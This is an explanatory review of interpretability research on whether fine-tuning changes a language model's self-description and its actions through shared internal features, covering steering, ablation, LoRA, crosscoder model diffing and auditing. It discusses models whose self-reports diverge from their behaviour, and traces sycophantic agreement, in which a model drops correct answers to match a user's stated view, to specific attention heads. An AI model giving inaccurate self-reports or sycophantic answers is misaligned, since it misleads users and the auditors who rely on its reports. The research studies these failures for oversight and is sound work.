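# Whether alignment fine-tuning changes a model's self-description and its actions through shared internal pathways

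## What would it mean for self-description and action to share an internal pathway?

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further, usually on a smaller and more specific set of examples. It can change both what the model does and how it describes its values or habits when asked. Researchers can use mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, to investigate whether the two changes have the same internal cause. The answer matters to anyone who hopes to predict a model's actions by asking it about them.

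In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, to make risky economic decisions, such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one. The training examples contained choices but no statements by the model about itself. The researchers then asked the model to rate its risk predisposition from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking), along with similar questions. The model described itself as risk-seeking, and the researchers classed every answer in the test set as showing awareness of the trained behavior.

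Training may have strengthened a general leaning toward risk inside the model that affects both its bets and its self-rating. That leaning would be a shared pathway, meaning an internal feature or route of computation on which self-description and action both causally depend. Training may instead have made two separate changes that happen to match, and the model's answers alone are not enough to tell which happened.

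### Inside the model

A base model is a language model after pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. Developers then turn it into an assistant by post-training. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes the usual stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues, and in preference training, it learns to favor the better of two candidate answers. Post-training also includes safety training, and it produces an aligned model. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct was already aligned, so the gambling experiment added a second, narrow round of training. Comparing base with aligned models and comparing aligned with narrowly fine-tuned models both bear on the question, but a finding from one comparison may not hold for the other.

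A transformer, the standard design for language models, splits its input into tokens and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back in. The running total, which is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers, is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Layers "read" from it and "write" to it by multiplying by a matrix. Because the stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, different layers can exchange different information in different parts of it without interfering. Every output passes through the residual stream, so self-description and action share a pathway in a non-trivial sense only if they depend on the same part of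 its content.

Researchers usually look for directions that represent that content. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) gives a simple example. Projecting the residual stream onto one direction yields a number that tracks how positive or negative a text is, and several methods of finding the direction produced nearly the same one. In this view, a feature is an interpretable property with its own direction. A feature for risk preference would have a direction along which the model's cautious and reckless states differ.

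There are two standard ways to test whether a direction matters. Steering adds a fixed vector v to the activations, h′ = h + cv, where c sets the dose, and the researcher checks whether the output shifts. Ablation by projection takes the direction out. If r̂ is a vector of length 1 along it, the operation, as *From Directions to Cones* (2025) gives it, is

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

The product r̂ᵀx is the amount of the feature in the current state x, and subtracting that amount along r̂ leaves none. Researchers do this at every layer because a later layer could otherwise add the component back. Ablation tests whether a behavior needs the direction, whereas successful steering shows that the direction is sufficient to produce it. Ablation also needs a control, such as removing a random direction. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), this changed the wording of 42 out of 50 completions but left the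 behavior in place, while removing the fitted direction eliminated most of the behavior. If self-description and action share a feature, it should pass these tests both on questions about the model and on the task.

Fine-tuning acts on the weights instead of the activations, and many experiments use a cheap version of it called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, kept each original weight matrix W frozen and trained a small correction beside it, so that for an input x the layer computes

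h = (W + (α/r)BA)x

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, and the constant α scales the correction. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the original. A square matrix of GPT-3's width, 12,288, has about 151 million entries, while B and A together have only 24,576 for a rank-1 correction. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two can suffice even at that size.

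When r = 1, A is a single row, so Ax is one number. B is a single column, so the adapter always adds the same vector, scaled by an amount that depends on the input. If the adapted matrix is the last one in its layer, the result is close to a steering vector whose strength varies. Bozoukov and colleagues got their perfect score with this kind of adapter, on one matrix in one layer.

### Three accounts of a gap between report and behavior

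A model's description of itself does not always match its actions. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), fine-tuning a model to avoid certain ingredients raised its compliance from 4% to 90%, but its score for stating these constraints on request fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) distinguish three explanations for gaps between report and behavior, and point out that researchers cannot tell them apart from prompts and outputs alone.

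The model may compute its self-description and its actions from different representations, with one behind a high score on a risk questionnaire and another behind taking a bet. Fine-tuning that changes the model's choices should then leave its self-description unchanged, and vice versa. The gambling result counts against a strict version of this view, because training on choices alone did change the self-description. Keeping the view requires assuming that the same training examples happened to change both representations.

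Or there may be one representation with two readouts. The model has a single internal state corresponding to its leaning toward risk, and separate later computations turn it into a rating in one context and a bet in another. Fine-tuning that changes the state should affect both outputs, whereas fine-tuning that changes one later computation should affect only that output. In the second case, a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) should still find the state intact. Laubrock found roughly this pattern for judgments about whether negated statements are true. Probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in all the models tested, but several base models answered as if they lacked this information, and their post-trained versions answered much better. In one of the four models that Laubrock traced, however, the representation of the statement also contributed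 strongly to the improvement. These results show that post-training can change a readout for judgments about a text, but not whether it does so when the subject is the model itself.

The remaining explanation is that the gap comes from how researchers elicit the two measurements. A questionnaire item and a card game are very different prompts, and they may never put the model in comparable states. If so, when fine-tuning changes mainly one measurement, that imbalance should shrink once the two situations match. Kocielnik and colleagues matched them by adding the same vector to the residual stream in both, and most kinds of vector still moved one output much more reliably than the other.

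Different representations are hard to distinguish from different readouts of the same representation, because the answer depends on which layer is examined. A question about risk and an actual bet go through the same early layers and end in different words, so their computations must diverge somewhere in between. The disagreement is over what the two computations share before that point. If they share only grammar and general knowledge, then they have a common pathway in a sense that nobody disputes and that doesn't help an auditor. If they also share the model's disposition toward risk, changing that disposition before they diverge should affect both outputs.

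### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the residual stream had only two coordinates, and the model's self-description depended on the component along (1, 0) and its action on the component along (0.6, 0.8). These are unit vectors about 53 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.6. Fine-tuning adds a vector to the stream, and each output changes by the dot product of that vector with that output's direction. If the added vector is (2, 0), the self-description changes by 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2 and the action by 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.2.

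| Update | Change in report | Change in action |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 1.2 |
| (1.6, −1.2) | 1.6 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 |
| (1, −2) | 1 | −1 |

The update (2, 0) changes both outputs, (1.6, −1.2) changes only one, and (1, −2) moves them in opposite directions. The model's readouts are the same in all three cases, so whether the outputs look coupled or independent depends on which update an observer sees. Partly overlapping pathways can still allow one output to change without the other. Every update that moved one output would also move the other only if both readouts lay along the same line. A single fine-tuning run that changes one output but not the other is therefore weak evidence that the two share no pathway.

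In this toy model, training on actions alone would push along the action's own direction, (0.6, 0.8), because that raises the action fastest. That update also raises the report by 0.6. Changing the report alone requires an update that cancels its own effect on the action, so the report moves less for an update of the same length. For example, the vector (1.6, −1.2) has length 2 and moves the report by 1.6, whereas an update of the same length along (1, 0) would move it by 2. If the cosine between the readouts were 0.99, an update of length 2 would change the report by only about 0.28 with the action held still. Partial overlap therefore makes joint change the default, and training has to favor separate change for it to happen.

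Ablation gives graded results too. In the state (2, 0), the report is 2 and the action is 1.2. Projecting out the action's direction leaves (1.28, −0.96), which reduces the action to 0 and the report to 1.28. In an experiment, partial sharing would look similar, with ablation eliminating one output and only reducing the other.

Real models have many layers with nonlinear steps between them, which limits how well this picture applies. Kocielnik and colleagues note that two directions can be geometrically separate at the layer where a researcher adds them and still depend on shared processing in later layers. A cosine near zero at one layer therefore does not rule out a shared pathway.

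### Agreement, common update and common feature

People who say that a model's self-description and actions "go together" may mean that the outputs agree, that one weight update changed both, or that both depend on the same internal feature. Evidence for one of these claims is often presented as if it supported another.

Comparing outputs is enough to check whether a model's self-description agrees with its actions. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, call a self-report faithful if it matches behavior, and grounded if it arises from the process it describes. They trained the model Qwen3-32B to choose between products on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, each with hidden preferences over five attributes such as price or noise, and asked it in separate prompts how heavily it weighted each attribute. At an early checkpoint, the preferences implied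 by the model's choices correlated 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with its choices. At a later checkpoint the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although training had never included a report. The model therefore learned to choose well long before it reported its preferences accurately. An accurate report may still not be grounded, and Atkinson and colleagues allow for a "correct confabulator", a model that describes itself accurately through some unrelated mechanism.

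A common update means that one change to the weights altered both outputs. Showing this requires comparing the model before and after training. A common update does not guarantee that the two outputs agree. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, the same kind of training produced good choices, but the models' reports correlated negatively with those choices. The characters' preferences were random, so reports unaffected by training should have shown a correlation of around zero. The update apparently changed the reports in the wrong direction, and Atkinson and colleagues do not explain why.

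A shared update also doesn't imply a shared feature. If the report in the toy example instead depends on (1, 0) and the action on (0, 1), an update of (1, 1) moves both by 1 even though they have no feature in common. Ablating either direction leaves the other output unchanged. The single vector in a rank-1 adapter could be a sum like this. The gambling experiment is therefore strong evidence that a very small update can carry over from choices to self-description, but much weaker evidence about what the two depend on afterwards. The size of an internal change is also a poor indicator of what an output depends on. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found that the layers fine-tuning altered most were largely unrelated to the layers containing the components that drove the task.

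The claim that self-description and action share a common feature is the strongest of the three, and it is the one an auditor needs. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) propose such a feature to explain results like the gambling case. They suggest that the model already represents the concept, that circuits for many tasks use this representation, and that fine-tuning steers activations toward it. They call this a "fuzzy hypothesis", which seems fair. To confirm it, researchers would need to intervene on the proposed feature and measure the effect on both self-description and action.

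Atkinson and colleagues trained small adapters, one character each, on top of the early and late checkpoints, and estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choices and to reports. The two sets of scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 in the 32 accurate self-reporters and 0.08 in the 32 inaccurate ones. Both tasks relied most on layer 38 in the accurate group, while in the inaccurate group reports relied most on layer 38 and choices on layer 49. The researchers then switched on only the weight matrices that mattered most for one task and measured the effect on the other. The accurate group needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share of that effect. These results are stronger evidence of a shared pathway than a common update alone, because they tie both outputs to the same parts of the adapter, but they do not isolate a feature that someone could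 remove. The two groups' scores also overlapped, so a low similarity in any one model is weak evidence about whether its reports are accurate.

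## How do researchers find what fine-tuning changed inside a model?

To test whether self-description and action depend on the same changed feature, researchers first have to find the features that fine-tuning changed. A fine-tuned model usually has the same layers as the original model, so researchers can run both on the same text and compare their activations at any layer. They call this model diffing. The methods range from subtracting one model's activations from the other's to learning a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries.

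### Subtracting activations

The simplest method takes the residual stream of each model at the same layer and token, and subtracts:

δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) applies this to 33 models trained on narrow topics, such as risky financial advice or false facts about baking. The researchers fed each pair of models 10,000 samples of web text unrelated to that training and averaged δ at each of the first five tokens. To turn the average into words, they inserted it into a prompt that makes a model repeat a token. For one financial model, the top words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Using the average as a steering vector produced a pitch for high-growth stocks in response to a request for a clean joke.

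The traces may depend heavily on how narrow the training was. Mixing ordinary pre-training text into the training data mostly removed them, and the researchers warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader fine-tuning, such as chat training.

A bigger problem for this question is that δ adds all the changes together. If fine-tuning altered a model's willingness to take risks and, separately, its representation of itself, δ would contain both changes, like the update (1, 1) in the earlier toy example. A large δ also doesn't guarantee a large effect, because later layers may make little use of it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) addresses this by multiplying δ by a matrix that approximates how a shift at one layer changes the final residual stream. The product reflects δ's downstream effect but still mixes all the changes into one vector.

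### The weight difference and its rank

Researchers can also compare the weights instead of the activations by computing ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(original). A singular value decomposition splits ΔW into pieces, each with one input direction, one output direction and a singular value that gives its size. The rank is the number of pieces with a singular value above zero. With LoRA, the rank cannot exceed the experimenter's chosen r. After ordinary fine-tuning, researchers have to measure the rank, and the result depends heavily on which measure they use.

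*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) shows that the measured rank of a fine-tuning update depends heavily on how rank is defined. By a count of singular values above 1% of the largest, one supervised fine-tuning update reached 97% of full rank. The noise baseline, the difference between two random initializations of the same model, reached 99.6%, so by this count fine-tuning looks almost like noise. But the baseline's stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest, was 4.5 times the update's. The two measures can disagree because stable rank gives less weight to small singular values. For example, if a matrix has one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1, all 100 pass the 1% cutoff, but the stable rank is (100 + 99)/100, or about 2.

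The concentration was still modest, since the top direction held only 4.2% of the update's energy (its total squared size). In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the ten largest singular values explained 10 to 19% of the difference between two versions of a 32-billion-parameter coding model. A rank-1 adapter was enough to produce the gambling model from the previous section, but these results suggest full training spreads its changes much more widely.

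Researchers can sometimes interpret parts of ΔW, the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) examines CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and finds that after fine-tuning on flower photographs, the leading directions of ΔW correspond to concepts such as "alpine flowers". But ΔW is the same for every prompt, so it cannot show which changes are active when a model talks about itself and which are active when it acts.

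### The crosscoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent and ideally corresponds to one feature. In 2024 Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for two models at once. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders with 73,728 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version.

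Write hᵇ and hᶜ for the base and chat activations on the same text. The encoder computes one activation for each latent j from both models together:

fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼᵇ·hᵇ + eⱼᶜ·hᶜ + aⱼ)

Here eⱼᵇ and eⱼᶜ are learned vectors, aⱼ is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from the same list of fⱼ values, each with its own directions:

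ĥᵇ = Σⱼ fⱼdⱼᵇ + aᵇ

ĥᶜ = Σⱼ fⱼdⱼᶜ + aᶜ

Training minimizes the errors of both reconstructions plus a penalty, with a constant μ that sets the penalty's weight:

loss = ½‖hᵇ − ĥᵇ‖ + ½‖hᶜ − ĥᶜ‖ + μ Σⱼ fⱼ(‖dⱼᵇ‖ + ‖dⱼᶜ‖)

The last term, called an L1 penalty, keeps most latents at zero on each token. Without it, the crosscoder could use thousands of latents at once, and none of them would have to be interpretable.

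If a latent helps to rebuild only the chat model, its base direction is useless and should shrink toward zero length. Researchers therefore sort latents by comparing the lengths, or norms, of the two decoder directions:

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖dᶜ‖ − ‖dᵇ‖) / max(‖dᶜ‖, ‖dᵇ‖)]

For a latent with norm 0.1 in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model, the fraction is (1.0 − 0.1)/1.0 = 0.9, so Δ = ½ × (1 + 0.9) = 0.95. Minder and colleagues label latents from 0 to 0.1 base-only, from 0.4 to 0.6 shared, and from 0.9 to 1.0 chat-only. This latent therefore counts as chat-only, as does any latent whose base norm is at most a fifth of its chat norm. It still contributes slightly to the base model's reconstruction. When its activation is 20, it adds a vector of length 20 to the chat reconstruction and one of length 2 to the base reconstruction.

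A feature classed as "shared" may still have changed, because Δ compares lengths and ignores direction. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) divides shared features by whether the aligned model preserves, amplifies, weakens or redirects the base model's direction. Redirected features could matter a great deal here, because a new direction may affect one readout but not another.

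### Two ways to mislabel a shared concept

Minder and colleagues found that many latents labeled chat-only represented concepts the base model also had. They traced the mislabeling to two effects of the L1 penalty.

One artifact, called complete shrinkage, can make a concept look exclusive to the chat model when the base model also has it. The penalty grows with the length of every decoder direction, so when a concept is weak in the base model, dropping its base direction can reduce the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. For a one-dimensional example with squared error, suppose the concept adds an amount s to a model's activation and the decoder supplies c. The loss for that model is ½(s − c)² + μc, where μ is the penalty's weight. This loss is lowest at c = s − μ, or at c = 0 if s is smaller than μ. With μ = 0.2, a concept of strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15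 in the base model gets 0.8 in the chat decoder and 0 in the base decoder. Δ is then exactly 1, although the base model has the concept. The missing 0.15 becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error.

In latent decoupling, the base decoder represents the concept through other latents. Suppose a concept has the same direction, of length 1, in both models. A single shared latent with activation α adds a penalty of α(1 + 1) = 2α. One chat-only latent and one base-only latent, each with activation α, add the same total, α(0 + 1) + α(1 + 0) = 2α. Both solutions reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss is identical and training can settle on either. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. More than half of these pairs fired mostly on different texts, which suggests that chat training had sometimes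 kept a concept but changed when the model uses it.

To detect both problems they introduced latent scaling. For each supposedly chat-only latent, they find the multiple β of its chat contribution that best fits the base model's activations:

βᵇ = the β that minimizes Σₓ ‖β fⱼ(x)dⱼᶜ − hᵇ(x)‖²

Researchers compute βᶜ the same way for the chat model and take the ratio βᵇ/βᶜ. Suppose a latent fires on 100 tokens, and its concept is equally strong wherever it is present, but it is present on all 100 tokens in the chat model and only 80 in the base model. The ratio is then 0.8, and the chat-only label is wrong. A ratio near zero supports the label. Researchers fit to the reconstruction error instead of the full activation to detect shrinkage, and to the reconstruction to detect decoupling.

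BatchTopK training prevents most of the bad labels that latent scaling would otherwise find after training. It drops the L1 penalty, so nothing pushes a useful base direction toward zero length. Instead, for a batch of n inputs, it keeps only the nk largest values of fⱼ(‖dⱼᵇ‖ + ‖dⱼᶜ‖) and sets the rest to zero, so k latents are active per input on average. Splitting a shared concept into two latents uses two of those nk values where one would do, so the two solutions in the decoupling example are no longer equally good under the training objective.

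The table shows how many latents each kind of crosscoder labeled as belonging only to the later model, and the share of those labels that Minder and colleagues judged false because the scaling ratio was above 0.6.

| Models compared | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 (67.1% false) | 134 (0.7% false) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 (49.5% false) | 97 (13.4% false) |
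| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 (58.1% false) | 17 (11.8% false) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 (95.5% false) | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after further reasoning training | 59 (98.3% false) | 0 |

They also checked whether the surviving labels matter for the model's output. They added the chat contributions of selected latents to a base activation, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the remaining gap between the resulting next-token probabilities and the chat model's own. They ranked 3,176 BatchTopK latents by Δ. Near the start of a response, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half only 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, Δ did not predict how much of the gap the latents would close.

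Even the BatchTopK crosscoder misses much of the difference between the two models. Over full responses, using all the latents closed 59% of the gap, while swapping in only the chat model's reconstruction error closed slightly more. Minder and colleagues also concede that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires in new situations. This makes it less useful for testing explanations such as the one Wang and colleagues propose, in which fine-tuning makes more use of a concept the model already had.

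### Reserving space for the differences

BatchTopK also has a bias, which favors shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so BatchTopK selects it over a latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in only one model. Narrow fine-tuning makes small, rare changes, so BatchTopK may select few latents specific to the fine-tuned model. The zeros in the table are consistent with this, although they could also mean that the training added little.

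In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) use a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, whose dictionary is divided in advance into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. It reconstructs A's activations from A's own latents and the shared ones, and does the same for B. An A-only latent has a B direction of exactly zero and gets no training signal from B's errors, so there is no training pressure for it to become shared. On synthetic data where the exclusive concepts were known, this design found more of them than a standard crosscoder did, but usually produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken think this is a good trade for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than raising a false alarm.

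They built the method to compare models with different architectures. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they found a latent that made the model claim to be ChatGPT when they amplified it. A latent found by comparing models can therefore control what a model says it is, although this result concerns only the model's name, not its dispositions. Most of the exclusive features they found corresponded to no meaningful difference in behavior. In preliminary experiments, the method also performed poorly when comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, which is the comparison needed here.

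Delta-Crosscoder addresses that case. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the latents for differences and add a second loss that trains these latents to predict the activation difference directly:

L = ‖(hᶠ − hᵇ) − (Wᶠ − Wᵇ)z‖²

Here hᶠ and hᵇ are the fine-tuned and original activations, Wᶠ and Wᵇ are the two decoders, and z holds the activations of the reserved latents, with all shared latents set to zero. Shared latents can still help with reconstruction, but they cannot account for the change. The training text includes each model's answers to general prompts, and both models process both sets. These answers differ wherever fine-tuning changed the model, so they make the change easier to detect than ordinary text would.

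Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models with known, narrowly trained behaviors. They took the three reserved latents with the most lopsided norms, steered with them, and inspected the texts that activated them most. They counted a model as a success if they found at least one causally relevant latent. The method succeeded on all ten models, compared with six for the Designated Shared Feature crosscoder, an earlier design that reserves latents for what the models share. In a control with two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, no latent stood out, so the method does not seem to produce false differences.

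In three of four kinds of test, Delta-Crosscoder was about as good as subtracting activations for guessing the subject of a model's training, and it was worse in the fourth. Its advantage for this question is that it gives separate directions, which a researcher can remove one at a time.

The fourth kind of test used a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. When Kassem and colleagues asked the model for its favorite animal while steering against the latent they had found, it avoided mentioning cats and answered that it had no favorite. The same steering had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. These results show that the latent influenced a stated preference. Testing whether it also influenced the model's actions would require a task in which the preference could affect a choice, such as picking a pet for a story.

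### Testing both outputs on matched prompts

A list of changed latents cannot show that self-description and action share a pathway. Some of the listed latents will affect neither output. Others may fire on both kinds of prompt but affect only one output, because later layers don't necessarily use every feature that is present. The list can also omit the feature that matters. If the model already had a leaning toward risk and fine-tuning changed only how later layers turn it into a bet, the latent for that leaning would look the same before and after fine-tuning. The list also depends on the method. For the same two Gemma models, one training rule produced a list of 3,176 latents and another produced a list of 134.

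An experiment on the gambling model would therefore need interventions as well as a diff. It would start with pairs of prompts, one asking the model how much risk it likes to take and the other offering it a bet. The prompts in each pair should have similar wording and length. Both should call for a one-token answer, such as A or B, because models can recover from an intervention partway through a longer response. When Minder and colleagues amplified a refusal latent in Gemma and asked how to make cheese, the model first declined, then described the process. If the self-rating were a single number and the action a long plan, a similar recovery could make the plan look unaffected by the intervention.

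The researcher would then train a crosscoder on general text mixed with these prompts and use latent scaling to check which latents had really changed. To remove a latent from the fine-tuned model, she would subtract its contribution at each token, h′ = h − fⱼdⱼᶠ, and measure both outputs again. Suppose fine-tuning had raised the average self-rating from 40 to 80 and the share of bets accepted from 30% to 90%. Three latents might then behave as follows (all numbers are invented).

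| Latent removed | Self-rating | Bets accepted | Shift undone in rating | Shift undone in bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 45% | 75% | 75% |
| Q | 44 | 87% | 90% | 5% |
| R | 78 | 42% | 5% | 80% |

Latent P would be evidence for a shared feature, and Q and R for separate ones. A model could easily contain all three kinds. The result for P would also need controls, because removing an important latent might just damage the model's handling of numbers or of questions about risk. Removing P should not affect the model's arithmetic or its rating of a cautious stranger, and removing random latents of similar strength should have a much smaller effect. Adding P's contribution to the original model, which had no gambling training, should raise both the self-rating and the share of bets accepted.

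Removing latents one at a time can miss a feature split across several dictionary entries, so researchers should also remove them in groups. If removing every changed latent affected neither the fine-tuned model's self-description nor its actions, the relevant change would probably be in the reconstruction error or at another layer. Whether the two share a pathway in that model would still be unknown.

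## What does ordinary post-training change between a base model and its aligned version?

The gambling adapter changed one habit in a model that Google had already trained as an assistant. Ordinary post-training makes far more changes at once, teaching a text predictor to answer questions, refuse some of them, and describe itself as an assistant when asked. Studies comparing base models with their aligned versions now cover several of these changes, but nearly all the studies measure actions, and there is little evidence on self-description.

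### What the chat-only latents respond to

Minder and colleagues found 134 chat-only latents in their BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, and all but one passed the check for false labels. To interpret a latent, they read texts that activated it at different strengths, guessed what it represented, and tested the guess on prompts they wrote themselves. Many of the latents track what kind of answer the user wants, such as a summary or a long reply. A few relate more to the model itself.

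One latent responds to personal questions. Its activation peaks at 57.1 on "When were you scared?" but only 15.7 on "When are people scared?", and it also fires strongly on questions about Gemma. It is the closest on the list to a self-description feature. However, it only detects a type of question and may not affect the answer, since the published steering results cover refusal latents, not this one.

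It is also one of the least chat-specific of the 134 latents. Its scaling ratio is 0.43, and only three of the others have a higher ratio. A ratio near zero would mean that the base model lacks the concept, so the base model probably already separates questions about "you" from questions about people in general, just less consistently. The older L1 crosscoder has a similar latent, for questions about Gemma and requests for its opinions, with a ratio of 0.28.

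Two more latents fire when the user says something false, so they are relevant to one of the model's actions, correcting people. Another fires when a question needs information the model can't get. "What is the current Gold price?" activates it at 52.4, while "What determines the current Gold price?" leaves it at zero. This latent would be a good candidate for a shared feature, because lacking live data is both a fact about the model and a reason to decline. One could test this by removing the latent and checking whether the model still declines and whether it still says, when asked, that it has no live data.

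Refusal involves several latents with different triggers. A request for bomb-making instructions activates one of them at 75.8 and leaves another, for stereotypes, at zero. A hostile remark about French people activates the stereotype latent at 47.9 and leaves the first at zero. Steering with these two latents on the harmless question about making cheese also produced different refusals. The first made the model cite complexity and safety, and the second, at five times the relative strength, made it warn against stereotypes. These latents therefore affect action, but the experiment did not include questions about what the model refuses, so it does not show whether they also affect self-description. If "I decline harmful requests" has an internal counterpart, it may be spread over several features.

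### The chat template

Special markers in a chat model's input show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on these template tokens. To test how much that matters, Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations on the template tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else, then ran the chat model's remaining layers. This brought next-token predictions at least as close to the chat model's own as adding the most chat-specific half of the 3,176 highest-ranked latents, which had closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response.

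A question about the model and an ordinary task both end with the same markers, just before the reply starts. Changes at those positions can therefore affect both kinds of reply, so they are a natural place to look for a shared pathway. But the two kinds of reply may not share a feature there, because the state at a marker can hold one signal for a question about the model and an unrelated one for a harmful request.

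The template also complicates the comparison. Pretraining does little to teach a base model what the template's markers mean, so some of the "new" latents may only reflect the chat model's having learned the format. Minder and colleagues also examined an L1 crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained on the same two models without the template. They found that 265 of its 16,384 latents (1.6%) were chat-only, compared with 4.3% in their own L1 crosscoder. They suggest the missing template and the smaller dictionary as possible reasons for the difference.

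### Heads that carry a user's opinion

Sycophantic agreement occurs when a model abandons a correct answer because the user has stated a wrong one. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traced this behavior to particular attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between token positions. The study used multiple-choice science questions that the model answered correctly on its own but incorrectly when the user named a wrong option.

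Their main tool was patching. They ran the model with the opinion in the prompt but replaced one head's output at the last token with its output from the run without the opinion. Let D be the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the user's answer. The head's effect is then

effect = (D_patched − D_opinion) / (D_plain − D_opinion)

If D is 4 without the opinion and −2 with it, the shift is 6. If patching one head then raises D to −1.3, the effect is 0.7/6, so that head accounts for about 12% of the shift.

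In the aligned Llama-3.1-8B, two groups of attention heads had large effects. Early heads, up to layer 16, carry the user's opinion to the last token, and heads from layer 17 onward retrieve whichever answer the model will give. To isolate retrieval, the researchers used prompts without a user opinion and swapped the letters of two options, which changed the correct letter. Patching only the four strongest early heads cut sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5% of the selected questions.

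Chen and colleagues then repeated the analysis on the base version. For both models, they replaced "I believe the answer is (B)" with "The answer is (B)", because they think models learn in post-training that "I" means the user and "you" means the model. The aligned model kept its chat template, which the base model doesn't have.

| | Early heads (opinion) | Late heads (retrieval) |
|---|---|---|
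| Shared by both models' top ten | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of effects across models | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope, aligned against base | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Average effect of ten strongest heads, base | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Average effect of ten strongest heads, aligned | 0.116 | 0.118 |

The base model already has both mechanisms. Post-training left answer retrieval almost unchanged and more than doubled the average effect of the strongest opinion heads.

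Some of that doubling could come from selection, because the ten early heads are the strongest in the aligned model, and heads picked for a high score in one model tend to score lower in another. But the late heads show no such drop. Dividing the slope by the correlation (1.33/0.68 ≈ 2) also suggests real amplification, since it implies that the early heads' effects are about twice as spread out in the aligned model.

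The effect is a share of the total shift, so a larger effect in the aligned model means that its shift depends more on these heads, not that it gives in more often. The opinion could sway the base model just as much through a larger number of weaker routes. The chat template may also account for part of the difference, since only one of the models had it.

This comparison covers only actions, and its details give some reason to doubt that the same change would affect self-description. Chen and colleagues found that moving an opinion head's output from one question into an unrelated one raised the probability of the first question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as moving a retrieval head's output did. They conclude that opinion heads mostly carry a pointer to the option the user prefers in that prompt. The question "Do you tend to agree with people?" contains no user-preferred option,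 so stronger opinion heads could make a model more sycophantic without making it rate itself as more agreeable.

A single self-rating may also cover more than one mechanism. When the user only asked "Are you sure?" instead of naming an option, the aligned model relied on a substantially different set of early heads, with only four of the top ten in common. Some of the heads it used after "Are you sure?" appear to suppress its original answer.

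### Value conflicts

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on dilemmas between two values, such as a nation's control over a river and the ecosystem downstream. It used the ten values in Schwartz's theory of basic human values, a widely used framework in psychology. GPT-4o rated how closely each answer resembled that of someone devoted to a given value. The main experiments covered ten aligned models, and an exploratory appendix compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B.

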